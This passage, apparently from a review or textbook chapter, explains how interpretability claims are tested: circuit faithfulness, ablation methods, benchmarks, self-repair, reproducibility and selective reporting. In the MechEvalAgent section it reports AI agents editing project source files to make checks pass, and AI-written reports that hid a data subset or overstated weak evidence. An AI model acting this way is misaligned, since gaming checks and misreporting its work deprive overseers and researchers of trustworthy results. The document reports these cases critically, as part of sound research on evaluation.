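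Researchers test for completeness because a faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough to produce the behaviour. A circuit with only one of them would reproduce the model's behaviour. But if researchers remove that mechanism from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still works normally. Wang and colleagues therefore say that for every set *K* of the circuit's heads, the gap in performance between the circuit without *K* and the model without *K* should be small.

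There are too many sets to try them all. Removing random sets or whole groups, such as all the name movers, gave small gaps. However, a search that built up sets step by step to make the gap as large as possible reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal margin. Most of the sets it found mixed heads from several groups, and the team could not say what they had in common.

A cruder circuit, which leaves out the heads that push against the right name along with several other heads, scores better on faithfulness than the full circuit. Its margin came within 0.1 of the model's, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. Removing heads at random showed that the cruder circuit was less complete, although the search found similarly large gaps in both. The minimality test is also lenient, because the researchers choose which other heads to remove before they test each one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge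 that their circuit fails the hardest tests.

### How the choice of ablation moves the score

The figure of 87% is the circuit's margin divided by the model's. Mueller and colleagues use a version that also subtracts the score of a model with every component ablated:

faithfulness = (circuit score − fully ablated score) / (full model score − fully ablated score)

A circuit that does no better than the ablated model scores 0, and one that matches the full model scores 1. A circuit can also score above 1, for instance by leaving out heads that make the right answer less likely.

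Two of the three quantities depend on how researchers ablate. In an invented example, the full model's margin is 3.6. Under mean ablation, the circuit has a margin of 3.0 and the fully ablated model 0.2, so faithfulness is 2.8/3.4, or 0.82. Under zero ablation, the same circuit has a margin of 1.6 and the fully ablated model −0.4, so faithfulness is 2.0/4.0, or 0.50. The same circuit in the same model could therefore look like a success or like half an explanation, depending on the ablation method.

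In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found similar instability. They list six choices that go into such a test, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections between them, what values to substitute and whether to substitute them at every token. No two of the seven earlier works they compared made the same six choices.

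Miller and colleagues then retested the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues had described it as connections between heads but had ablated whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections at the token positions in the original description, which they consider the closest match to the original claim, the median score rose to well over 100%. Ablating at every token position lowered the scores. Substituting values from individual sentences instead of averages also lowered them, though for connections this difference was not statistically clear. Scores were substantially higher when they calculated the percentage for each sentence and then averaged than when they averaged the margins first.

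The scores behind these averages also vary widely between sentences. Some sentences scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's margin is close to zero. A circuit could therefore look faithful on average because sentences where it overshoots offset those where it falls short.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. They illustrate this with a tiny network that computes what share of the tokens so far are "x". Researchers know how it works because its weights were compiled from a short program. One of its connections matters only because it carries the tokens' positions, which are the same in every text. The connection therefore counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not under patching from another text, which supplies the same positions.

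An earlier comparison of circuit-finding algorithms used the zero-ablation circuit as the right answer, but the algorithms relied on patching and appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same method for both the reference circuit and the algorithms, and adapted two of the algorithms to work on connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. For the indirect-object task, they suggest zero ablation for studying what makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation for studying what makes it output the right name, given that it will output one. Interpreting a faithfulness score therefore requires knowing how the ablation was done.

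### Pass-or-fail tests

Even with a full description, it is unclear how high a faithfulness score should be. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, wrote tests that a circuit can pass or fail. The strict ones are demanding:

- *Equivalence*: on a random input, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outscore each other.
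- *Independence*: once researchers remove the circuit, the scores of what remains have no statistical relationship to the full model's.
- *Minimality*: no connection in the circuit is as dispensable as connections that researchers add to it at random.

The team tested two circuits in compiled networks and four that researchers had found in trained networks. The four were the indirect-object circuit and circuits for continuing a repeated pattern (induction), naming the next argument in Python documentation (docstring) and choosing an end year later than a start year (greater-than).

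| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test is so strict that a circuit whose margin was 0.01 too low on every sentence would fail it as surely as a useless one. Passing the equivalence or independence test can also be weak evidence, because it means only that the test detected no discrepancy, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real one.

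Their more flexible tests compare a circuit with random ones, much like the null controls described earlier. The indirect-object circuit was more faithful than random circuits that included 90% of the model. But the team could delete about 20% of its connections, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little loss of faithfulness.

Shi and colleagues also tested removal by replacing activations with values from altered sentences. Oddly, removing either of these two circuits this way did more damage than removing the whole model. The pattern disappeared when they set the activations to zero instead (zero ablation). They conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit, especially when the replacement values come from altered sentences.

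Most of these tests check which parts matter, so a circuit could pass them even if the researchers who found it were wrong about what those parts compute. *Causal scrubbing*, introduced in 2022 by Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, also tests what the parts compute. If the duplicate token heads pass on only the position of the first "John", as a researcher might claim, then their output on this sentence could be swapped with their output on any other sentence where the repeated name first appears in the same place. In causal scrubbing, researchers make every replacement the hypothesis permits, throughout the network, and check whether the model still performs the task. Wang and colleagues' experiment with positions and names was a small test of this kind.

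To do this thoroughly, researchers have to treat every route from input to output separately, so that a head can have different values on different routes. Miller and colleagues call this approach rigorous but often impractical, because the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. Even if a hypothesis passes the test, other hypotheses may pass it equally well.

### The MIB benchmark

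Researchers rarely test published circuits in the same way, so they had little basis for saying one method of finding circuits was better than another. The MIB benchmark fixes the tasks, the altered inputs and the scoring, and keeps some test data private. Its tasks are arithmetic, identifying indirect objects, and answering simple multiple-choice questions about colours and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The benchmark also includes a small network that the team trained to contain a known circuit.

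The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. If *f*(*k*) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share *k* of the connections, the two summary scores are

CPR = ∫ *f*(*k*) d*k*  and  CMD = ∫ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*

CPR, the *circuit performance ratio*, is higher when the circuits do the task well, even if they do it better than the model. CMD, the *circuit-model distance*, is 0 when circuits of every size behave exactly like the model, and increases if they do the task better or worse than it does.

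Running a separate ablation for each connection is slow, so most of the leading methods estimate the effects from gradients. One of these, EAP-IG, did best overall in Mueller and colleagues' original results. For indirect objects in GPT-2 small, it had a CMD of 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. On the harder science questions in Llama, the best method's CMD was higher, at 0.18.

The slower, more accurate method, which ablates each connection in turn, was not reliably better than the gradient methods. On the network with a known circuit, it scored 0.28 out of 1 at distinguishing the right connections from the others, while random guessing scored 0.44 and the best gradient method scored 0.81. The team ran the slower method on fewer examples, which may partly explain its low score. They also point out that the effects of single ablations may not predict the effect of ablating many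 connections together.

A second part of the benchmark tests whether methods can find the intermediate steps of a procedure. One hypothesis is that models add two-digit numbers by carrying the one, as people do on paper. If researchers find where the model stores the carry and patch it from 30 + 47, which needs no carry, into 17 + 25, which needs one, the answer should change from 42 to 32. In Llama, the best method got the predicted answer 65% of the time in its best layer, compared with 45% for patching the whole activation. In Google's Gemma 2, the results were at chance. These models may not carry the one, or they may store the carry in a form that the methods miss.

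Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions from examples of what each patch should do, did best on most tasks in this part. SAE latents did no better than the individual numbers in the activation. But DAS has the advantage of being trained to find a specific variable.

Progress since then has been uneven. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition in which three teams entered the circuit part and one entered the other. The best entries combined several methods or discarded connections whose effects were inconsistent. For indirect objects in GPT-2 small, CMD improved only from 0.03 to 0.02, while the best CPR rose to 2.43, from 1.85 for the leading gradient method. A CPR of 2.43 means that the circuits' faithfulness averaged 243% over all sizes. Such circuits identify the components that help with the task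 but imitate the model poorly. The entry with the best CMD on other tasks had a CMD of 0.45 on one task, far worse than the 0.09 of a simple gradient method.

The 2026 entries have added variety, but none is a clear winner. The method in *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) scores about as well as the gradient methods on three tasks. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that the benchmark's circuit part works with whole attention heads and MLPs, so it is coarser than much current circuit research.

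In October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues reported that a single untuned run of their method, JuntaLearner, beat the published circuits of another recent method on CMD. It also led on two measures the team added. The first is how much of the behaviour disappears when researchers patch the circuit, and the second subtracts from this the damage that the same patch does to unrelated tasks. JuntaLearner's lead on the first measure is unsurprising, because it usually trains directly on the effect of patching a set of parts. Its lead on CMD is more informative, though the team ran the comparison itself and used the public test data.

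### An illusion in patching

All these tests assume that if a patch changes the output as expected, the model was using what researchers patched. This is not always true when they patch only a direction in the activation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe the problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, and the imaginary layer from the start of this section illustrates it.

In that layer, a favourable review has the activation (1, 0) and an unfavourable one has (−1, 0), and the later layers use only the second number, *y*. Patching either number alone does not change the output.

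Now suppose a researcher patches along the diagonal, the direction (1, 1)/√2. The difference between the two activations is (2, 0), and the part of it that lies along the diagonal is (1, 1). Adding this part to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1), an activation that never occurs on any review. The output changes because the patch has used the sentiment information in *x*, which doesn't affect the output, to switch on *y*, which the model wasn't using to distinguish reviews. This change makes it look as if the model represents sentiment along the diagonal, when it doesn't.

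The diagonal would also pass a reading test, because favourable reviews lie at +0.71 along it and unfavourable ones at −0.71. A method that searches for the direction that changes the output most would tend to find directions like this one. The usual comparison with a random direction might not help in a space with hundreds of dimensions, because a random direction would hardly change *y*. Patching the whole layer does reveal the problem here. It gives (1, 0) and has no effect, which would be strange if the model were using a direction in that layer.

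Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The group includes developers of DAS, one of the criticized methods. They argue that the definition of an illusion is too broad because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They also attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how those researchers trained and evaluated their directions.

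The objection to the definition is partly right, because a direction in a large model will usually have some component that later layers ignore, and that alone does not make the direction a mistake. But the arithmetic of the example is the same however a direction is trained, so a successful patch still doesn't show which pathway produced the effect. The two sides disagree less than the word "illusion" suggests. Makelov and colleagues do not reject patching along directions, and they discuss what further evidence would show that the model uses a given direction. Wu and colleagues say the examples moved the field forward.

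### When other parts compensate

The patching illusion can make an unused direction look important. Ablation can lead to the opposite error, because removing a part that the model does use may have little effect. Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once. These heads write the answer, so the margin should have fallen sharply, but it fell by only 5% because other heads had begun to copy "Mary" to the output in their place. The team added eight of these *backup name movers* to the circuit.

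Wang and colleagues guessed that this *self-repair* came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated, even in models trained without dropout, so dropout isn't required for self-repair, though it may encourage it.

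Rushing and Nanda (2024) report in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that self-repair also occurs on general training text, not just on artificial sentences about Mary and John, and in several families and sizes of model. It usually restores only part of a head's effect, and the amount varies greatly between texts. Sometimes the rest of the network overcorrects, so the ablated head appears to have been harmful.

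Some of this self-repair happens without backups. Before a model produces its scores, it rescales the running total of all its layers' outputs to a standard size. If removing a head shrinks the total from 10 to 9, the rescaling makes everything that remains about 11% larger. Rushing and Nanda identify this rescaling as one source of self-repair and small groups of neurons as another.

Self-repair especially undermines tests of necessity, because a part that performs a function alone in normal use may still appear unnecessary when researchers ablate it. Ablating the sentiment neuron barely affected accuracy, which could mean that the network never relied on it or that other neurons took over. Measurements of faithfulness are less vulnerable to self-repair, because researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, including any backups they have not found. But they can then miss those backups,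 which is why Wang and colleagues needed the completeness test.

Self-repair can even reverse the ranking of components by importance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a necessity effect of 0.14 when they patched the name movers as a group and 0.74 when they patched the backups. Judged by these figures, the backups would be the main mechanism. The team compares this to a standard puzzle about causation, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Her throw caused the break, but the bottle would have broken without it because Billy's rock was on its way.

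We can resolve the puzzle by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits the bottle. Vaidyanathan and colleagues similarly hold some of the later components at their values from the normal run, so that those components cannot respond to the patch. Since nobody knows in advance which components will compensate, the researchers average over many choices of which to hold fixed. With this method, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

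Holding components fixed has a drawback, which is that it puts the network in a combination of states that no input would produce. The corrected figures are better for explaining how GPT-2 small normally arrives at "Mary". But a researcher who wants to stop a model from doing something by removing the parts responsible needs the uncorrected figures, because the backups will still be there when the model runs.

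## Would another team reach the same explanation?

Two teams that study the same behaviour in the same model can reach different explanations for three reasons. First, the original code may not run or may not reproduce the published numbers, in which case somebody has to fix it. Second, the code may work but give a different answer with new sentences, another random seed or other reasonable settings. More data or averaging may help with this. Third, two incompatible explanations may both pass the researchers' tests. More data of the same kind can't resolve this, because the tests don't distinguish between the explanations.

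### Rerunning the code

Reviewers rarely have time to run a paper's code. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, a group of AI agents that checks interpretability research. The agents read a project's report, run its code, try to replicate the work and test whether the findings carry over to another model or new data. They record the results on a checklist of yes-or-no items.

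The team tried the system on 30 research outputs. AI research agents produced 20 of them, half by testing a hypothesis from an established paper and half by exploring an open question, such as which circuits handle sarcasm. The other ten were code repositories that human researchers released with their papers.

Over 90% of the projects failed at least one item on reproducibility, but most of these failures were not failed replications. Projects failed items about the code and its execution 60% of the time on average, compared with 13% for items about whether a replication matched the original. Common execution errors included missing packages and arrays of the wrong shape, and the AI researchers often fixed their own errors a few steps later.

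Some failures were more serious. One AI-written report gave a correlation of 0.66 as evidence for its circuit, but the replication got 0.72 because the original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention. Another report concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance. One human-written repository lacked the code for two experiments in its paper.

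To check MechEvalAgent, three of the paper's authors worked through the same checklists by hand, with one person per project. They agreed with the agents on 89% of items about whether conclusions fitted the evidence, and on about 81% of items for both reproducibility and generalisation. The humans found 87 failures. The agents caught 67 of these and reported 51 more that the humans had missed. The humans also rated the agents' assessments, giving average scores of at least 4.7 out of 5.

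The evidence for the 51 extra issues is weaker than these ratings suggest. The raters had helped to develop the system, nobody double-checked their judgements, and they rated only one of the agents' three runs, although a failure in any run counted. Some of the extra issues may also reflect the agents' stricter reading of the checklist. Much of the disagreement about reproducibility was over repeated blocks of code, which the agents penalised as redundant and the humans did not.

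Running the code made a large difference. Agents that could only read the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreed with the humans about 45% of the time on average. The full system took about an hour or less per project, compared with 2.2 hours for a person. But in early runs the agents sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, so the team restricted their access.

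### When the circuit changes with the data

Even code that works correctly can produce a different circuit when run on a new sample of sentences. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this variation in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They studied EAP-IG and related gradient methods, which average each connection's estimated effect over many sentences and keep the most important connections.

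Results vary even from one sentence to the next. When the team measured each connection's effect in GPT-2 small exactly, without gradients, the standard deviation across sentences was often about half the mean. With EAP, the simplest of the gradient methods, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Averaging over *n* sentences divides this variation by √*n*. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 sentences will still typically be off by 10%. This hardly matters for a connection far above the cut-off, but it can move a borderline connection into or out of the circuit.

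The team repeated the whole search on 100 resampled datasets, each drawn with replacement from the original sentences. They also repeated it on new datasets of the same kind and on paraphrased prompts. The tasks were identifying indirect objects, making verbs agree with their subjects and choosing a later year. The models were GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters each. To compare two circuits, the team divided the number of connections in both by the number in at least one, a measure called the *Jaccard index*.

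| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Inputs on which the circuit and the model gave different answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentences resampled from the same set | 0.56 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.56 share about 72% of their connections. Resampling the same sentences changed the circuits more than collecting new sentences did. One likely reason is that a resample repeats some sentences and leaves out about 37% of the originals, so it contains less information than a fresh dataset of the same size. The paraphrasing figures leave out the verb task, so they are not strictly comparable with the others.

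Settings mattered even more in some cases. On the indirect-object task in the instruction-tuned Llama, two gradient methods found circuits of six and nine connections with only one in common. Mahale saw similar disagreement when varying the settings on GPT-2 small. But all the Llama circuits for this task had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs. They would have failed a faithfulness test, so their instability is weak evidence about circuits that pass one.

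Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the average Jaccard index and the variation in circuit error over at least 100 resamples. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index is above 0.8. They also recommend reporting how the circuit changes with the settings and with the strength of the intervention. In GPT-2 small, for example, changing the amount of noise in the altered inputs changed which components seemed important.

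The index counts every connection equally, so it could obscure a stable core in a circuit whose less important connections vary. The team acknowledges this and suggests that researchers might eventually report a distribution over possible circuits instead of a single one.

### Sparse autoencoders and the random seed

SAE training starts from random weights, so researchers can test how stable the result is by changing only the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same layer of a small Pythia model, using the same data in the same order. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity.

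The researchers paired the latents of two SAEs twice, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing. Only 42% of latents met this standard. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%. When the team trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in any one SAE had no match in the other eight.

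Earlier results were more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust across two seeds, and other work on GPT-2 found that over 90% of latents were shared. Those SAEs were smaller and of an older type, which Paulo and Belrose also found more stable. In their experiments, longer training increased the overlap and larger dictionaries reduced it.

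Shared latents were easier to explain on average, but many unshared ones also scored well, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single SAE therefore misses some interpretable latents that training with another seed would have produced. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, but that researchers should not treat its latents as a complete list of the features the model uses.

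The instability may matter less than it seems from the percentages. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the stable latents are mostly responsible for reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones have little effect and mostly respond to rare surface details of the text. As a group, though, the unstable latents occupy much the same region of the activation space from one seed to the next. Different seeds seem to divide this region along different directions, like maps of the same area with grids at different angles. If so, a claim about the region could hold across seeds even when a claim about one latent does not.

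### Two explanations that pass the same tests

Instability may come from too little data, or it may be a sign that several explanations fit equally well. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data would narrow it down to one value. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether interpretability's usual standards identify a single explanation, using networks small enough to check every candidate.

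One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check whether only the left input is 1 and whether only the right input is 1, then output 1 if either is true. The intermediate steps differ, so one might expect to tell which procedure a network uses by looking inside it.

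The team tried every circuit in the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They found an average of 536 ways per circuit to label the neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate procedures and searching for neurons that behaved like the procedures' intermediate steps when patched. Both procedures fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

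Many labels can fit the same neuron because researchers have to decide which activations count as "on". Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when one is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if activations above 0.2 count as "on" and AND if only those above 0.7 do, and each label is right for every input.

Larger networks allowed more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

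These are toy networks, and the test for circuits was lenient. A circuit passed if it gave the right answers on its own, whatever the rest of the network was doing, so some of the 85 may be smaller circuits with extra parts that don't change the answers. Stricter tests, such as Wang and colleagues' test of completeness, might rule out many of them. But choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate.

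*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates two causes of this problem. One is *underspecification*, where the data fit many explanations, as often happens with probes and SAEs. Researchers can reduce it by restricting which explanations they allow. The other is *overdetermination*, where the network itself contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient to produce the behavior, like the name movers and their backups. Researchers need more targeted interventions to deal with overdetermination.

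### When the translation is too flexible

To test whether a network follows a particular algorithm, such as adding by carrying the one, researchers need to translate its activations into the algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search (DAS) does this linearly, by rotating the activation space. Researchers then patch one variable, translate back and measure how often the output matches the algorithm's prediction.

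In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) dropped the requirement that the translation be linear. They proved that, under five assumptions, a perfect translation then exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm that solves it. The key assumption is that each layer's activations still determine exactly which input the network received. A flexible enough translation can therefore identify the input, run the algorithm itself, and choose an activation that makes the later layers give the required output.

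The other assumptions are fairly mild. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are, and for every output there must be activations at each layer that produce it. The network must also have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, and it must solve the task.

In the experiments, flexible translations succeeded even when the last assumption failed. The team tested Pythia models on identifying indirect objects, using an algorithm with one variable, the order in which the names appear. Flexible translations scored 100% on test sentences for models with random weights. They also scored nearly perfectly throughout the largest model's training, although that model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

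A linear translation may miss information that the network stores in a non-linear form, but a translation with no restrictions can make the test meaningless. Nobody has a principled rule for how much flexibility to allow. Hewitt and Liang used random labels to address the same problem with probes.

In practice, flexible translations sometimes fail to find a match. On another task, one valid algorithm scored about 50% with every kind of translation, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to their flexible translations being too weak. On the indirect-object task, linear translations scored nearly perfectly only when the model was fully trained. A high score from a linear translation can therefore still be informative, especially if the same method fails on a random network.

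### Does an explanation need to be unique?

One reply is that people can use an explanation without knowing that it is the only one. Méloux and colleagues compare having several explanations of a network to having the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results. On this pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it helps people predict or control what the network does, and researchers should say which of these is their goal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes this view.

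Researchers may not need to choose between competing explanations that agree on whatever people need to know. If two circuits both predict a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, an engineer who wants only those predictions can use either. But if an engineer deletes one circuit to stop a behaviour, the other may still produce it. Explanations that agree on every input tested can also disagree on new ones, so it matters which is right when people want to predict how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations.

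### The dispute over group multiplication

Two teams published conflicting explanations of small networks that learn to multiply elements of a *group*. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Multiplying two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and the network has to predict the result. Modular addition, like adding hours on a clock, is a simpler case.

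In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues claimed that the networks represent each element as a matrix and multiply the matrices. In 2024, Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network on the same task and argued that it relies on *cosets*, certain subsets of the group. One coset contains every rearrangement that moves the first object to third place.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both earlier teams had missed. The networks learn small sets of vectors, and the matrices rearrange the vectors within each set. The main example has a set of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The rearrangements that move one given vector to another form a coset, so each earlier team had found part of the same structure.

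If the inputs are *x* and *y*, a part of the network scores each possible answer *z* by

score(*z*) = −Σ [*b* · ρ(*x*⁻¹*zy*⁻¹)*b*′] × max(0, *a* · (*b* − *b*′))

The sum runs over all pairs of vectors *b* and *b*′ in the set, *a* is a fixed vector, and ρ turns a rearrangement into its matrix. When *z* is the right answer, *x*⁻¹*zy*⁻¹ leaves everything in place, so the square bracket equals *b* · *b*′. For five evenly spaced vectors of length one, this is 1 if *b* and *b*′ are the same and −1/4 if they differ. Pairs with *b* = *b*′ contribute nothing because the last factor is zero, and the minus sign makes the other pairs' contributions positive. A wrong answer moves some *b*′ onto a different *b*, which changes −1/4 to 1 for that pair and lowers the score.

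To test the explanation, the team turned it into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every pair of inputs. A less complete explanation gives a weaker guarantee or a slower program. For rearrangements of five objects, the program ran three times faster than trying every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The team could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

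More than half of the networks did not get this guarantee, so the new explanation may be incomplete too. The team also had to turn its rivals' explanations into programs itself, and someone else might have translated them better. Still, testing the explanations this way was more useful than arguing over which one sounded right. Resolving the dispute took a closer look at the weights and a stricter test. Rerunning the code or collecting more data would not have settled it, since anyone could already test these networks on every possible input.

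### Reviewing after publication

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses this dispute to argue that reviewing should continue after publication. Both earlier papers had passed peer review, but readers could not tell how they fitted together until the third appeared. Useful criticism of published work often exists but is scattered across forum posts, social media and private messages.

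The proposal, which Lan and colleagues published at the ACL conference in July 2026, has three parts. The first is a shared platform where researchers could post replications, negative results, partial results and criticisms at any time, and get credit for them. The second is a set of guidelines for good experiments, which researchers would propose and debate on the same platform, citing evidence for each. The third is software that records which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. If an assumption turned out to be false, the software would mark the claims that depend on it as doubtful and alert the people following them. AI agents could help by tracing these dependencies and running the code, much as MechEvalAgent does.

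Lan and colleagues argue that practical success, such as steering a model, doesn't remove the need for guidelines, because people still have to define what counts as success and a benchmark may not represent the conditions in which they will use the model. To address the objection that standards could discourage original work, they propose to keep the guidelines minimal, require a justification for each and let researchers revise them.

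The platform might have brought the two explanations of group multiplication together sooner, but somebody would still have had to find the structure that both teams missed. The platform also depends on researchers doing work that currently earns them little recognition. Lan and colleagues have not yet recruited users or tested the idea, and plan to start with surveys and workshops.

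## Were the examples and the behaviour chosen because they worked?

An explanation can pass a null control, an intervention and a replication, and still mislead readers about how often the method behind it works. Suppose a method gives a satisfactory explanation for a quarter of prompts. A researcher who tries it on 20 prompts can expect five successes, and a paper that shows only those five makes the method look as if it always works. A researcher whose method works on only 5% of prompts could also report five successes after trying 100.

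Five successes are much stronger evidence if the researcher picked five prompts at random and reported every result than if they selected the five successes from a larger set. A method that works a quarter of the time has a (1/4)⁵ chance, or about one in a thousand, of succeeding on all five random prompts. The printed examples might look the same in either case, so readers can't judge them without knowing how many other cases the researcher tried.

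Researchers can select for what worked when they choose which texts to use to show what a neuron responds to, which neurons to show, or which behaviour to explain. Leavitt and Morcos note that people who judge results by eye can cherry-pick without intending to.

### Reading only the strongest examples

To find out what a neuron represents, researchers often rank a large set of texts by how strongly each one activates the neuron, then look for something the top few have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried this on BERT's last layer with four sets of sentences.

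The sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly differed between datasets. Among questions from the website Quora, they were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In novels, they described people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Any one of these lists would have seemed to justify a label for the neuron, but that label would not have fitted the other two.

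The team then measured how common such patterns are. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences and recorded whether each set had a pattern. Some sets were the top ten for a neuron, some were the top ten for a random direction, and some were random sentences. The annotators did not know which sets were random sentences.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
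| --- | --- |
| Top ten for a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Top ten for a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) |
| Random sentences | 4 of 29 (14%) |

The annotators found far fewer patterns in random sentences, so they were not imagining the patterns they reported. But a random direction produced patterns as often as a neuron did, so a clear pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is no evidence that the neuron is special. The patterns also changed with the dataset the sentences came from, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

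Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences in its activation space. It gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to come from the same cluster and resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the furthest sentences in one dataset come from a different cluster than those in another. Some neurons did track a concept, in the sense that certain words became steadily more common as activation rose, but often only in some datasets.

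The experiment covers one fairly old model, and the team checked earlier layers only informally. Still, it gives researchers good reason to test a label on more than one source of text. They should also look below the top of the ranking, because the top ten Quora questions were 0.006% of the questions in the set, and a neuron may respond moderately to many texts unrelated to its label. Leavitt and Morcos recommend showing where any printed example lies in the full distribution.

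### Testing the best-explained neurons

Researchers can also choose which neurons to present. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used each explanation to predict the neuron's activations, and the explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real values. About 1,700 of the explanations, or 0.6%, scored at least 0.8.

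Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 of these high-scoring explanations for two kinds of error. The first was false positives, which are phrases that fit the explanation but do not activate the neuron. To find them, the team had GPT-3.5 list phrases that fitted each explanation and put them into sentences. The second was false negatives, which are phrases that activate the neuron but do not fit the explanation. For these, the team searched a large body of text for phrases that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fitted.

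On average, neurons responded to 64% of the phrases that fitted their explanations (the *precision*), and only 50% of the phrases that activated a neuron fitted its explanation (the *recall*). For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" and to part of a sentence about Philadelphia, but not to a sentence about Thursday. The explanations did contain some information, since they averaged 0.56 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with zero for explanations assigned to neurons at random.

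The original scores missed many of these errors because they came from only ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues describe a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, but this can lower the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages. If one passage in a thousand contains it, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%.

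Among the 300 neurons, the original scores also did not predict which explanations did better in the new test. Those scores were all between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a correlation harder to detect. But choosing the highest scores from a ten-passage test probably favours explanations that happened to be tested on passages that suited them, so some of them would do worse on any second test.

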